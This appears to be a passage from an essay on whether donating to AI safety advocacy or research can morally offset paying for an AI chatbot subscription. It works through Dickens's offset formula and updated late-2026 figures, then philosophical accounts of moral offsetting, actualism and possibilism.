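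The type of organisation matters too. Most American charities that accept tax-deductible gifts face strict limits on lobbying. Advocacy organisations in another tax category can lobby freely, but their donors get no deduction. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors should give to the advocacy organisations because they are severely short of money and research groups are not. This is a good argument for a subscriber, who loses very little without the deduction on $240.

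Lobbying for AI safety also has well-funded opponents. A reader commenting on the news site Transformer noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation of AI. A donation that mostly provokes the other side to spend more achieves little. Even successful policy work can fail to make AI safer if lawmakers pass a weak rule and consider the problem solved, or if they learn how powerful AI could be and decide that their own country must build it first.

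### Advocacy for slower development

Advocacy for slower AI development comes closest to reversing the effect of a subscription, which brings dangerous AI slightly nearer. Dickens argues for funding this advocacy in *Where I am donating in 2024*. He thought there was a disturbingly high chance that alignment research would not be finished before superintelligent AI arrived, and was most optimistic about persuading governments to slow or pause its development. His donations included $5,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbying for a pause.

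Dickens chose public advocacy partly because so few people funded it. In 2024 he called PauseAI the only organisation doing it and a good bet, though he thought it was too early to say whether it was doing a good job. He also gave $5,000 to a project testing which messages about AI risk persuade people, because there was so little evidence. The field now has more than three times as much money, so his reasoning about neglect needs rechecking, but large funders still have reasons to avoid this kind of work. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

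That caution also points to the main way advocacy could fail. A campaign that seems extreme can make moderate regulation harder to defend, and one that dwells on how powerful AI will become can attract investors and governments to it. Dickens had a similar worry about a project explaining how AI could speed up AI research. He guessed that a better explanation would make people more eager to use AI that way.

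Advocacy and lobbying seem to me better than technical research for offsetting acceleration, because they aim to slow development and the largest funders are less willing to pay for them. This argument relies on how advocacy and lobbying are supposed to work, since nobody has shown that donations to PauseAI have delayed anything.

### AI risk has no tonne

Carbon offsets have a big advantage over any of these donations because the harm and the benefit are measured in the same unit. Someone whose flight emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide can look for a project that removes two tonnes. Probst and Egli warn that one tonne of credits can be worth much less than another, since some projects store carbon for centuries and others for a few decades. But the shared unit allowed researchers to find that five credits in six were probably worthless. Researchers would have to decide what to count before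 they could begin a comparable study of AI offsets.

A subscription and a donation to advocacy could be compared by how much each changes the arrival date of dangerous AI. If the subscription brings it forward by a millisecond and the donation delays it by a millisecond, they cancel out. But a successful research project may make everybody safer without delaying anything. To compare research with a subscription, a donor needs to know how much a delay reduces the danger. If a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, then research that lowers it by a hundredth of a point is worth about four days of delay. If a year's delay would lower it by only a tenth of a point, the same research is worth just over five weeks. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer changes as more people work on safety.

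The natural measure of a donation's effect is the change in the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can measure that probability before and after a grant. Organisations can count papers, people trained or meetings with legislators. *Beyond carbon measurement* points out, in the case of farm carbon, that measuring something accurately doesn't establish what caused it. AI safety groups have barely started to examine what causes the results they count. A post listed alongside *Donate less to AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers and found that none had published a comparison group. Programmes that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had only asked the participants.

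Such trials are possible, for example by following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. They would show whether a programme produces more safety researchers, but not how much safer each researcher makes the world.

Without a unit for measuring AI risk, it is also hard to tell whether a donation reduced the risk or increased it. A useless carbon credit usually leaves emissions about where they were, but a donation to AI safety work could add to the danger it was supposed to cancel if the work makes models more marketable or sets off a backlash against regulation.

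### Whether the benefit arrives in time and lasts

Baras raises a problem with carbon offsets that is more serious for AI. The emissions happen now, but the project that offsets them may take years, and in the meantime the planet warms faster and people have less time to adapt. He reports that the airline Lufthansa offered immediate reductions at €770 a tonne, compared with €20 for reductions ten years later.

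A late carbon offset still does some good because it removes gas that would otherwise go on warming the planet, but AI safety work does no good if it is finished after a catastrophe. Many people in the field think the danger could arrive within a few years. A subscription payment also takes time to have an effect, since the company has to order chips and train a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have the staff and suppliers to spend new money quickly.

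Donations often take longer to be put to use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round to applications in April and published its recommendations at the end of September, and the groups then still had to hire people. A dollar given to MIRI may be added to three years of reserves, although MIRI says that larger reserves make it more confident about hiring now. Projects on Manifund can receive money within days. Coefficient Giving says that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to grow, and *We need unhobbled donors* urges individuals to give quickly to neglected projects, before a large but slow influx of new philanthropic money arrives. These arguments favour donating the whole year's offset at the start of the year, to a group that will spend it soon.

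The permanence requirement is easier to meet for AI than for carbon in one respect, because a delay or safeguard only has to last through the period of danger, not for centuries. But it may not last even a few years. A new government can repeal a law, a company can drop a voluntary promise, and a method for controlling this year's models may fail on next year's. If a campaign wins a six-month pause and companies use it to stockpile chips, they could make up much of the lost time as soon as the pause ends.

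## How much an offset would cost

Premise 3 is that a donation of some size reduces the danger at least as much as the subscription increases it. For a plan that costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, people have proposed donating from $10 to $240 a year. Ladish gave a dollar for every dollar he expected to spend. Dickens's model gives an average of about $209. Someone replying to Jacob Watts, who wanted to pay a safety organisation to host an open model, said $10 would be more than enough.

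The $209 and $10 figures come from the same formula. The main difference is the input for how much it would cost to undo the harm that AI companies do.

### Matching percentages

The commenter who replied to Watts thought he shouldn't worry about paying $20 a month to an "evil company" for something that made him more productive. If he wanted to offset it anyway, he could give $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Another reader asked why the donation should be 1/24 of the subscription. The commenter had not thought about it, but suggested a way to be more precise. The method treats the subscription as if the company had found a $20 bill on the ground. It assumes that a 1% rise in safety spending cancels a 1% rise in spending on capabilities (work that makes AI more powerful), and then uses figures for how much the world spends on each.

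If, based on 2025 figures, AI companies spend $66 billion a year and safety groups spend $55 million, a year's subscription is about 3.6 billionths of the companies' spending. The same share of the safety groups' spending is 20 cents. The suggested $10 is 50 times that.

In *Boycott OpenAI*, McCluskey (2024) announced that he had cancelled his subscription in protest at OpenAI's ethics. Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the comments that offsetting ChatGPT would cost less than $1 a month, and that he would happily push a button that gave $1 to the LTFF and $20 to OpenAI. He said he believed this strongly but was not justifying it there.

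The proportional rule makes sense if the danger depends only on the ratio of AI development spending to safety spending. Raising both by 1% leaves that ratio, and so the danger, unchanged. Because development spending is so much larger, each dollar spent on safety would then offset hundreds of dollars spent on development.

The rule has some merit, since the first few people working on a neglected problem can often do more than the thousandth. But under it, if safety budgets fell by 90%, the price of an offset would also fall by 90%, even though the world would be in more danger. If the whole field spent $1,000 a year, a subscriber could cancel their share of the harm for far less than a cent. The rule can be roughly right only while safety groups have enough staff and projects to turn extra money into results. The commenter allowed for this by suggesting that people pick a different ratio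 if they prefer.

### Dickens's model

Dickens follows the money through more steps. His calculation comes to:

donation = *S* × *v* × *e* × *C* / *E*

| Symbol | Meaning | His estimate in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The subscription payment | $20 a month |
| *v* | Company valuation gained per dollar of revenue | About 7, possibly as high as 36 |
| *e* | Extra spending per dollar of valuation | 5% to 20% |
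| *E* | Yearly spending by AI companies | $66 billion |
| *C* | Yearly cost of cancelling all the harm from that spending | 10 to 100 times a safety budget of $30–100 million |

The figure of 7 is a typical ratio of valuation to revenue for a startup in 2025, and 36 is the ratio at which Anthropic had just raised money. He suggested that the gap reflects hopes for future products, which one more subscriber today barely affects. He looked briefly for evidence on how funding grows with revenue and found nothing useful. The range for *e* comes from how much capital AI companies and other startups have usually raised relative to their valuations.

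With middle values, a $20 payment raises the company's valuation by $140. At 10 cents of spending per dollar of valuation, the company spends another $14. If $1.8 billion of safety work would cancel the harm from the industry's $66 billion of spending, the proportional donation for $14 is about 38 cents. With the highest values in his ranges (*v* at 36, *e* at 20% and *C* at $10 billion), the $20 payment leads to $144 of extra spending and needs a donation of about $22.

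Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone owes the same offset as someone who puts the chance at 1%, if their other estimates are the same. Let *H* be the total expected harm from a year of AI company spending. A dollar paid to a company adds *v* × *e* × *H* / *E* of expected harm, and a dollar donated removes *H* / *C*. The offset ratio is the first amount divided by the second, so *H* cancels. The commenter who proposed the proportional rule also thought that the chance of doom wasn't a major consideration. It can still matter indirectly, because people who think the danger is greater often also think it would cost more to remove.

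The share of company spending that goes to research cancels out in the same way. If half of every dollar goes to research, that halves both the subscriber's contribution and the total it is compared with.

The proportional rule is a special case of this formula. It sets *v* × *e* to 1, so that a $20 payment adds $20 of spending, and *C* to what the world already spends on safety. Dickens assumes that cancelling the harm would take 10 to 100 times that amount.

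Dickens's figure for *E* seems to contain a mistake. He lists 2025 fundraising of $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He assumes that these three companies account for half of AI spending and that the money lasts 18 months. Their total is $63 billion, so doubling it and spreading it over 18 months gives $84 billion a year, not $66 billion. He may have left out Anthropic, which would give $66.7 billion. The correction lowers every result by about a fifth, taking the average from 87 cents to 68 cents, but this hardly matters when the other inputs are so uncertain.

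Other weaknesses matter more, and Dickens names several himself. He says he has "no clue" what *C* really is, and that money alone clearly can't make AI safe, though the model requires that it can. In the model, a donation also does as much good as the average dollar spent on AI safety, but a careful donor might do better. Linch (2024), in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, argued that the fund filled gaps left by others, for example by supporting early-stage safety researchers outside the major AI companies.

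The formula also cannot give a negative answer, because none of its inputs is negative. Dickens accepts that paying Anthropic might be good, and any real chance of that would lower the average. In his first draft, he also suggested that payments might do some good by funding the companies' own alignment work, but he dropped the idea because he saw no strong reason to expect that more revenue would increase alignment spending.

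### Why the average is far above the median

The model's average offset is 87 cents per subscription dollar, more than 14 times its median of 6 cents. Dickens explains that a subscription probably does little harm, but has a small chance of needing a much larger offset.

Multiplying uncertain numbers usually produces an estimate whose average is higher than its median. If the right ratio is equally likely to be 0.6 cents, 6 cents or 60 cents, the median is 6 cents but the average is about 22 cents, because the highest value is 54 cents above the median while the lowest is only 5.4 cents below it.

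Dickens built the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. Squiggle normally treats a range such as 5% to 20% as covering 90% of the probability and adds a long tail of higher values. If the model's results have the shape that usually comes from multiplying such ranges, an average 14 times the median means that the highest one-eighth of cases account for about seven-eighths of the average. Donating 87 cents per dollar would be enough in the other seven-eighths of cases. About one case in 20 would need more than $2.70 per dollar.

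However, the ranges in the post can't produce both of his published figures. With *E* at $66 billion, the highest ratio they allow is $1.09. Half of all cases are at or below the median of 6 cents, so even if the rest were all $1.09, the average couldn't exceed 58 cents. The model must therefore have included some values outside those ranges.

Squiggle's usual tails aren't enough to explain the difference. If *v* has a median of 7 and a 5% chance of being above 36, and the other ranges are as Dickens wrote them, the median offset is just under 2 cents and the average is about 4.5 cents. For the average to reach 87 cents, at least one input must have had a much wider range, probably *v* or *C*. Most of the published average comes from extreme cases that the post doesn't describe, so it is weak evidence that a subscriber should donate anything close to 87 cents per dollar.

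### The same sums in late 2026

The companies' accounts now allow a better estimate of how much spending goes with each dollar of revenue. Multiplying *v* by *e* cancels the valuation and leaves the capital investors add per dollar of revenue. In 2025, OpenAI raised about $3.06 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic about $2.89. Dickens's middle values imply 70 cents, and his highest values $7.20. Using $3 with his other middle values would give about 8 cents per subscription dollar, close to the median he reported.

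But his method counts only the investors' money, and companies also spend the subscriber's dollar. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's total spending was about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's was about $1.03. A reasonable update replaces *v* × *e* with a middle value of 1 and a high value of 2.

A commenter on adekcz's call to cancel ChatGPT suggested another approach, treating each subscriber as a share of OpenAI's ability to make money. OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $84 billion a year, and its more than 100 million paying users brought in about half of its revenue. Half of that spending, divided among those users, is at most about $420 each, or $1.75 for every dollar of a $240 subscription. That falls between the middle and high values.

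These figures are averages over all revenue. If the company has cash to spare or the subscriber is a heavy user, an additional dollar of revenue could have almost no effect, and any of the proposed donations would then more than offset it.

AI companies' yearly spending has grown too. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $154 billion a year. If they account for half of the industry's spending, as Dickens assumed of his three companies, the industry spends about $300 billion a year. Counting only these two companies would double every late-2026 sum below.

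Safety funding for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, far above the $30–100 million in Dickens's model. That range was already too low when he wrote.

We can either keep Dickens's dollar range for *C*, $0.3 billion to $10 billion, or apply his multiple of 10 to 100 to the field's larger current budget. The middle value of his dollar range is $1.8 billion, almost exactly what the field now receives. If that were right, current safety funding would be cancelling all the harm that AI companies do, which hardly anyone worried about AI believes. Applying his multiple instead puts *C* between $18.5 billion and $185 billion, with a geometric mean of about $58 billion.

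| Calculation | Extra spending per $1 paid | *C* | *E* | Donation per $1 paid | Donation per year on a $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, middle values, 2025 | $0.70 | $1.8 billion | $66 billion | $0.019 | $4.58 |
| Dickens, highest values, 2025 | $7.20 | $10 billion | $66 billion | $1.09 | $262 |
| Proportional rule, 2025 | $1 | $55 million | $66 billion | $0.0008 | $0.20 |
| Proportional rule, late 2026 | $1 | $1.85 billion | $300 billion | $0.006 | $1.48 |
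| Dickens's formula, middle values, late 2026 | $1 | $58 billion | $300 billion | $0.19 | $46 |
| Dickens's formula, high values, late 2026 | $2 | $185 billion | $300 billion | $1.23 | $296 |

The late-2026 sums range from $1.48 to $296 a year, a 200-fold difference. Changing the spending per dollar from 1 to 2 accounts for a factor of 2, and *C* accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

### What it would cost to undo the harm

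Dickens called *C* the hardest number to estimate. He suspected that spending 100 times as much on alignment research alone would not be enough. He thought 100 times would probably be enough if some of the money went to governance, policy and advocacy, and some to work that multiplies the money's effect, such as spending $1 to get AI companies to put $10 more into safety research.

Even if he is right about the total, an individual donor may pay much less than the average price. His formula assumes that every safety dollar does equal good, but usually the best projects get funded first and later money achieves less. Suppose each doubling of safety spending removes an equal share of the harm, and removing all of it takes 100 times the current budget. That is between six and seven doublings, so the next one removes about 15% of the harm for $1.85 billion, while the last removes the same share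 for about $90 billion. Someone donating now is paying for the start of the next doubling, and on these assumptions would need to give about $7 a year to offset a $20 plan. If ten times the current budget were enough, the donation would be about $3.40 a year.

Dickens and the commenter can both be right, he that making AI safe would take 100 times more money and the commenter that $10 a year is plenty. Dickens's figure is based on the cost of the whole job, while the proportional rule is based on the effect of an additional dollar.

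The assumption of diminishing returns may not hold for safety work, though. Half of a method for controlling superintelligent AI may be useless without the other half. Spending on a campaign for a law can have no effect for years before the campaign suddenly succeeds. If groups can't find people to hire, extra money achieves little until they can. In cases like these, the next dollar could do less good than the average one, so even Dickens's high figures could be too low.

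Judging which of these is closer to the truth requires evidence about what AI safety donations achieve. Better company accounts have narrowed the range for extra spending per dollar, but nothing comparable exists for *C*, so any offset price depends mostly on opinion about how hard it is to make AI safe.

### Whether to pay the average or the median

On a $20 plan, Dickens's median comes to $1.20 a month and his average to $17.40. The average is the better figure to use because the argument is about expected harm, which includes unlikely but serious cases. The median doesn't reflect how serious those cases are. A person who donated the median would give too little half the time, sometimes by a factor of 40 or more.

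The average cost of cancelling the harm completely has a different problem, because it isn't the same as the donation whose expected benefit equals the subscription's expected harm.

Suppose safety work is equally likely to be easy or hard. Cancelling the harm of one month's subscription takes $1 if it is easy and $100 if it is hard, so the average cost is $50.50. But a $2 donation is enough to cancel that harm in expectation, because it removes two months' harm in the easy case and 2% of one month's harm in the hard case, which averages out at just over one month's harm.

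The $50.50 average is so high because the case where donations work worst gets the most weight. If the uncertainty were instead about how much harm a payment does, the average would be the right amount to give. In Dickens's model both are uncertain, but *C* has the widest stated range, so the amount that balances expected harm is probably well below 87 cents and could even be below the median.

Speeding up AI is probably more dangerous if AI is hard to make safe, which pushes the amount back up. In the example, suppose that a month's subscription does ten times as much harm in the hard case, and that offsetting that harm still costs $100. The donation that balances expected harm rises from $2 to $10, still far less than $50.50.

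A subscriber choosing between Dickens's two figures should pay the average. This is probably more than the expected harm requires, but overpaying costs about $16 a month, which still goes to work the subscriber believes in, whereas underpaying leaves other people exposed to a risk the subscriber meant to offset.

### The case for one to one

When Daniel Eth asked Ladish why he had matched his spending exactly, Ladish answered that he had no principled reason and saw nothing special about 1:1 except that it was "a decent schelling point". A Schelling point is an option that people choose without discussing it because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. Ladish doubted that rough calculations of the harm would be much use, but he was open to arguments that they would be.

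The calculations mostly support his doubt. Between 2025 and late 2026, the middle estimate from Dickens's formula rose from $4.58 to $46 a year, mainly because safety funding was much larger than he had assumed. A subscriber who followed the formula would have increased their donation tenfold without learning anything about how dangerous their subscription was. A one-to-one rule stays the same from year to year, and it is easier to promise in public because other people can check it without agreeing on a model. Dickens also settled on a one-to-one rule, rounding his figure of 87 cents up to a dollar.

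Most subscribers could afford the simple one-to-one rule, but the amount is not trivial. Kirby Plessas, who uses chatbots to plan family parties and tweak cocktail recipes, told Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that the help she gets is worth the $40 a month she pays for ChatGPT and Gemini together. A one-to-one offset would add another $40 a month. The middle late-2026 estimate would add about $7.70, and the proportional rule about 25 cents.

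The rule bases the donation on the subscription's price rather than the harm it causes. A programmer on a $200 monthly plan would owe $2,400 a year even if their usage lost the company money. Someone on a free plan would owe nothing, although adekcz argued that their data might be worth more to OpenAI than a subscription. Calculated offsets have the same flaw when they start from the subscription price.

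Donating a dollar for every subscription dollar leaves a large margin for error. It is more than enough in four of the six calculations in the table and falls slightly short in the other two. Some of that margin may be needed, because every calculation assumes that the donation adds to safety work. Nobody knows whether AI donations fail as often as carbon credits, about five in six of which represented no real cut in emissions. If they do, a subscriber would have to give six times as much, and the middle late-2026 estimate would rise from 19 cents to $1.16 per dollar.

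A donation that adds to safety work offsets a subscription of the same size as long as each donated dollar can undo the harm from a dollar of AI company spending. TheoC told Ladish that a dollar for each dollar was surely too little. He would be right if undoing the industry's harm cost more than about $300 billion a year, roughly 160 times what AI safety work now receives.

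## What an offset could change about the buyer's act

Premise 4 is that buying a subscription is no worse than not buying one if a donation removes at least as much expected harm as the subscription adds. Philosophers have examined much the same claim about eating meat.

*Moral Offsetting* (Foerster 2019) describes Jeff, who used to avoid meat because producing it harms animals. He then worked out that giving $200 to animal charities would prevent as much harm to animals as a year of eating meat would cause. He would much rather eat meat and give the $200 than do neither, so he now eats meat and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would. Ladish's position is roughly the same, with ChatGPT in place of meat and GovAI and MIRI in place of the animal charities.

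The donation could change the moral standing of Jeff's act, or of Jeff himself. In what Foerster calls wrongness offsetting, the bad act would be wrong on its own, but doing both the bad act and the good act is permissible. In blameworthiness offsetting, the bad act may still be wrong, but someone who does both acts is no worse a person than if they had done neither. Premise 4 is a claim about the purchase, so it requires something close to wrongness offsetting, though blameworthiness offsetting might be enough for some subscribers.

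In *Do You Need to Morally Offset Your Guilty Pleasures?*, Boyd (2025) applies the distinction to his own use of AI, mostly to make silly pictures for friends. He worries about the energy AI consumes and its unlicensed use of artists' work, not about acceleration. He finds it strange to think that a donation could make his AI use harmless, since the thing he felt guilty about is still there. He suggests that the donation may instead make him less bad.

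Both of Foerster's definitions describe a full offset. A smaller donation might make a wrong act less wrong without making it permissible. Ladish's view that offsetting is much better than doing nothing requires only that the donation make the act less wrong.

### What counts as an offset

Foerster sets three conditions to exclude cases where a good act indisputably makes up for another act. One is that the bad act must still do harm when paired with the good one. Leaving a child at soccer practice would be wrong if you never came back, but a parent who picks the child up later has harmed nobody and has nothing to offset. In a later blog post, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), Foerster argued that carbon offsets fail this condition because they stop the buyer's emissions from doing harm. A donation might also fail the condition if it delayed dangerous AI by exactly as long as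 a subscription hastened it. That would make premise 4 easier to defend.

Offsetting also requires that you could do the good act without the bad one. Suppose you can reach five people in danger only by stepping on a bystander's foot. The rescue justifies the step but doesn't offset it, because you couldn't have rescued them otherwise. Donating to offset an AI subscription usually meets this condition, since people can give to MIRI without paying for a chatbot. An alignment researcher who can't do the same work with a free or open model is more like the rescuer, and can defend the subscription without donating anything.

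Finally, the person must do the good act in order to offset the bad one. A subscriber who gives to GovAI for other reasons hasn't offset anything in Foerster's sense, however much they give.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that the offset works. Foerster lists further limits that a defender of offsetting might accept, and one of them could require a larger donation. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help, so the moral reason to donate might have to be two or three times as strong as the reason not to buy. If that meant tripling the donation, the middle estimate for late 2026 would rise from 19 to 57 cents per subscription dollar, which is still less than the full dollar donated in a one-to-one offset.

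### Four options

*Can we offset immorality?* (Askell, 2016) sorts the choices into GOOD, OFFSET, BAD and BEST. One of its examples is a steak paired with a $50 donation to an animal charity, where the donation comes from money Askell would otherwise have spent on new sneakers. The table applies these categories to an AI subscription. For illustration, we assume that a year's subscription adds 10 units of expected harm and the donation removes 12.

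| Option | What the person does | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | Does not subscribe or donate | 0 |
| OFFSET | Subscribes and donates | −2 |
| BAD | Subscribes only | +10 |
| BEST | Does not subscribe, and donates anyway | −12 |

OFFSET does slightly better than GOOD, as premise 4 requires. But BEST does better than either, and maximising consequentialists think we must always do whatever has the best results. They seem bound to reject offsetting, since anyone who can subscribe and donate can also donate without subscribing.

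Askell replies that this objection applies to GOOD as well. Someone who boycotts ChatGPT and keeps the $240 has also passed up BEST, and leaves the world two units worse off than someone who offsets. So a maximiser who objects to offsetting can't claim that the ordinary boycotter does better. Premise 4, read literally, still holds, because OFFSET can be no worse than GOOD even if both are wrong. But that doesn't show that subscribing and offsetting is permissible.

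The table leaves out what the buyer gets from the tool, which consequentialists also have to count. In the earlier illustrative figures, a year's subscription had between a one in four million and a one in 4,000 chance of causing a death. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $2.50 at the lower probability and $2,500 at the higher. For someone who gets $1,000 of value from a $240 subscription, the harm far exceeds the benefit at the higher probability, but at the lower one the purchase does much more good than harm even without a donation.

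### What the buyer would otherwise have done

Whether BEST counts against the buyer depends on a dispute between actualists and possibilists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the dispute with the example of a professor who procrastinates. A student asks her to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes it, the student will get no offer. She is able to agree and write the review, but if she agreed, she would not write it.

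Possibilists judge an act by the best the person could do afterward, so they think the professor ought to agree. Actualists judge it by what she would actually do, so they think she ought to decline.

Suppose two subscribers, Nina and Omar, make the same payments to OpenAI and the same donations to AI safety work. Nina would donate nothing if she cancelled her subscription, while Omar would donate just as much. Possibilists hold that both do wrong by subscribing, because both could cancel and still donate.

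Actualists hold that Nina may subscribe, because cancelling would move her from OFFSET to GOOD and raise expected harm by two units. They hold that Omar may not, because cancelling would move him from OFFSET to BEST and lower expected harm by 10 units. Foerster reaches the same verdict on Jeff, whom actualists excuse only if he would not make the extra donation as a vegetarian.

This is an awkward defence of offsetting. Omar is more generous than Nina, yet he does wrong by making the same payments that are permissible for her. Given the figures in the table, under actualism it would even be wrong for Nina to cancel. Possibilists complain that actualism lets people escape obligations just because they are disposed to behave badly. In an extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody,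 but actualists must say that he ought to kill one.

Advice based on possibilism can also be terrible. On this view, the professor should accept even if her failure to write the review would lead to a disaster. A friend who persuaded Nina to cancel, knowing that she would then donate nothing, would make things slightly worse. Askell finds possibilism implausible for this kind of reason. She thinks BEST may be irrelevant to a person who would not bring it about.

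But the professor's failure lies in the future, whereas Nina can cancel her subscription and donate in the same ten minutes. Holly Smith, who developed an early version of actualism, later changed her theory because of cases where someone makes two choices at once. A driver behind a slow truck in a tunnel is about to change lanes illegally without speeding up. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she should speed up, which would disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't going to speed up, it seems she should stay in her lane. But if she does both, she hits the truck. Smith concluded that we shouldn't treat what a person is freely doing now as fixed when we decide what else they ought to do now.

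Nina is in a similar position when she pays. "I wouldn't donate if I cancelled" is a poor excuse, because she can change that choice on the spot. Philosophers called securitists take into account what a person would do only where the person can't control it now. Nina has a better excuse if the donations run over several years and she knows from experience that she forgets them without a monthly bill to remind her.

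Nina may not know whether she would have donated anyway. *Probabilism* offers a way to settle the dispute when a person's future choices are still open. A simpler calculation shows how much the uncertainty could matter. If there is a 50% chance that she would have donated anyway, her subscription leads on average to only half of the donation's benefit, or six units, which is less than the 10 units of harm. With the figures in the table, the benefit is at least as large as the harm only if that chance is no more than one in six.

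Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, propose using "ought" in two senses. Their example is Brandi, whose friend Ellen, a mediocre musician, has invited her to a gig. Brandi could go and be supportive, but if she did go, she would get irritated and hurt Ellen badly. Timmerman and Cohen say she morally ought to go but in practice ought to stay away. Likewise, Nina morally ought to cancel and donate. If she isn't going to do that, she ought in practice to subscribe and donate rather than subscribe and keep the money.

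This seems the fairest description of most AI offsets. It explains why Ladish could think his donation was much better than nothing without claiming it was the best he could do. But it doesn't amount to wrongness offsetting, because Nina still does something wrong.

### Satisficing, rules and duties

Some moral theories that are less demanding than maximising consequentialism leave more room for offsets. Satisficing consequentialists require people to do enough good rather than as much as possible. If each act has to do enough good by itself, Foerster points out, a donation can't make a harmful purchase permissible, but it can if the requirement applies to everything a person does in a lifetime. Even then, a $240 subscription and its offset will rarely determine whether someone has done enough good.

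Rule consequentialists ask which rule would have the best results if people generally followed it. Foerster thinks a rule against offsetting would probably do best, because it would require people to give up the harmful act and make the donation too. The answer may change if we ask which rule would do the most good if people generally accepted it. People often break rules they accept, so an easier rule that more people keep might do more good than a stricter one.

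Suppose that each dollar donated to AI safety work undoes the harm of a dollar paid to an AI company. Compared with subscribing and donating nothing, offsetting undoes one dollar's worth of harm for each dollar of the subscription price, while canceling and donating that price improves things by two dollars' worth. A rule that permits offsetting therefore does more good than one that requires people to cancel and donate only if more than twice as many people would follow it. That seems quite likely for a product people use every day. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in about $20 billion a year from consumers. If a tenth of its paying users matched their payments with donations, AI safety work would receive about $2 billion more a year, roughly double what it gets now.

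A competing third rule would tell people to cancel their subscriptions and leave donations up to them. On the same assumption, each person who cancelled would do as much good as each person who offset, so the better rule would be the one more people followed. Foerster makes a similar point about commonsense morality, which is easy enough for most people to follow and arguably doesn't allow offsetting.

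Kantian ethics leaves little room for offsets. In the version Foerster uses, we must never treat a person merely as a means, and being good to one person doesn't change whether we have used another. Kantians also recognise imperfect duties, such as helping others, which we must carry out sometimes but not always. If you have to help either Gail or Ben, helping Gail makes it permissible not to help Ben. This resembles an offset but applies only to failures to help.

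Foerster does not apply this to AI, and it isn't obvious that a subscriber uses anyone. A liar needs the victim to believe the lie, but Nina's plans don't depend on the people whom AI puts in danger. A Kantian might find nothing wrong with her subscription and treat her donation as part of her ordinary duty to help. Someone who thinks she knowingly exposes others to a risk of death for her own convenience would disagree, and would say that a donation can't put that exposure right.

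Duty-based ethics can allow offsetting in another way. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) imagines a machine that is about to give an innocent person a mildly painful shock. The more weight on its scale, the more the shock will hurt. A bystander who prefers blue weights to red ones puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one-pound weight off. The victim has no more reason to complain than if the bystander had walked past.

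Yet the red weight is on the scale when the shock comes, and it adds to the pain. Deigan concludes that the usual moral rule against doing harm is slightly wrong, and proposes instead that people should not make a net addition to any harm. This would permit a subscription if the donation reduced the same harm that the subscription increased, but that is hard to check when the harm is a worldwide risk.

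### Motive and blame

Even if buying remains wrong, a donation might stop the purchase from counting against the buyer. Bad acts usually make people morally worse and good acts make them better, so enough good would seem to cancel the bad. Foerster objects that people may deserve little credit for a good act they do only to cancel a bad one.

He draws on the philosopher Julia Markovits, who argues that people deserve praise for an act to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it right. Giving to an animal charity is good because it helps animals. If Jeff gives only to keep his own record clean, he isn't acting for that reason, so he earns no credit that could offset the blame for eating meat.

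Jeff might instead want to avoid leaving the world worse than it would otherwise have been. He would probably want that only if he cared about the animals or people in it, so his motive overlaps with what makes the donation good, and he deserves some credit. Most people have mixed motives. Foerster isn't sure that partial credit for a $200 gift would outweigh the blame for a year of eating meat, but he thinks an exceptional act could. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger mostly to clear their conscience still deserves a lot of credit, even if it is only 5% of what they would deserve with a purer motive.

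A donation to AI safety work is good because it makes a catastrophe less likely. A subscriber who cares about that will want to know whether MIRI can use the money and will switch to another group if it can't, but someone who mainly wants to stop feeling guilty can stop thinking about it once the receipt arrives. Wanting to relieve guilt is also a reason to prefer the lowest price. Late-2026 estimates for offsetting a $20 plan ran from $1.48 to $296 a year, and choosing $1.48 because it is the cheapest way to feel better does little to improve a subscriber's moral record.

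Wanting to leave the world no worse can explain the donation but not why the buyer keeps the subscription. Someone moved only by the danger of AI would cancel and donate anyway. People who offset also want the tool. Their concern can still be sincere, since most people who help others do so within limits that suit them.

Ladish seems to have been thinking mostly about others, since he hoped his public pledge would help people coordinate. He said he wouldn't "dock anyone points" for not offsetting small payments. If he is right that such payments deserve no blame, nobody needs to donate to make up for them, and the case for donating rests on the good it does.

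### Donations already planned or owed

Dickens could have declared that his earlier donations to AI safety covered his Claude subscription many times over. Instead, he added $240 a year.

On Askell's account he was right to do so, because an offset must be additional, and his earlier donations would have done the same good even if he had never paid for Claude.

Even the donor may find it hard to tell whether a gift is additional. Someone who gives about $10,000 a year and chooses the amount each December could add a $240 offset and then round the rest down without noticing, since the total varies by more than $240 from year to year anyway. Setting the ordinary donation first, as a fixed sum or a share of income, makes the addition easier to see. Taking the offset out of spending money, like Askell's sneakers, is better still. Money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations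 until the donor recommends a charity, can't serve as an offset because the donor has already given it away.

A donation that someone has promised, or owes for some other reason, raises a similar problem. Foerster suggests that an act may offset another only if it goes beyond what duty requires, and such a donation would not. For example, nobody can make up for eating meat by not murdering people, even though there is a very strong moral reason not to murder.

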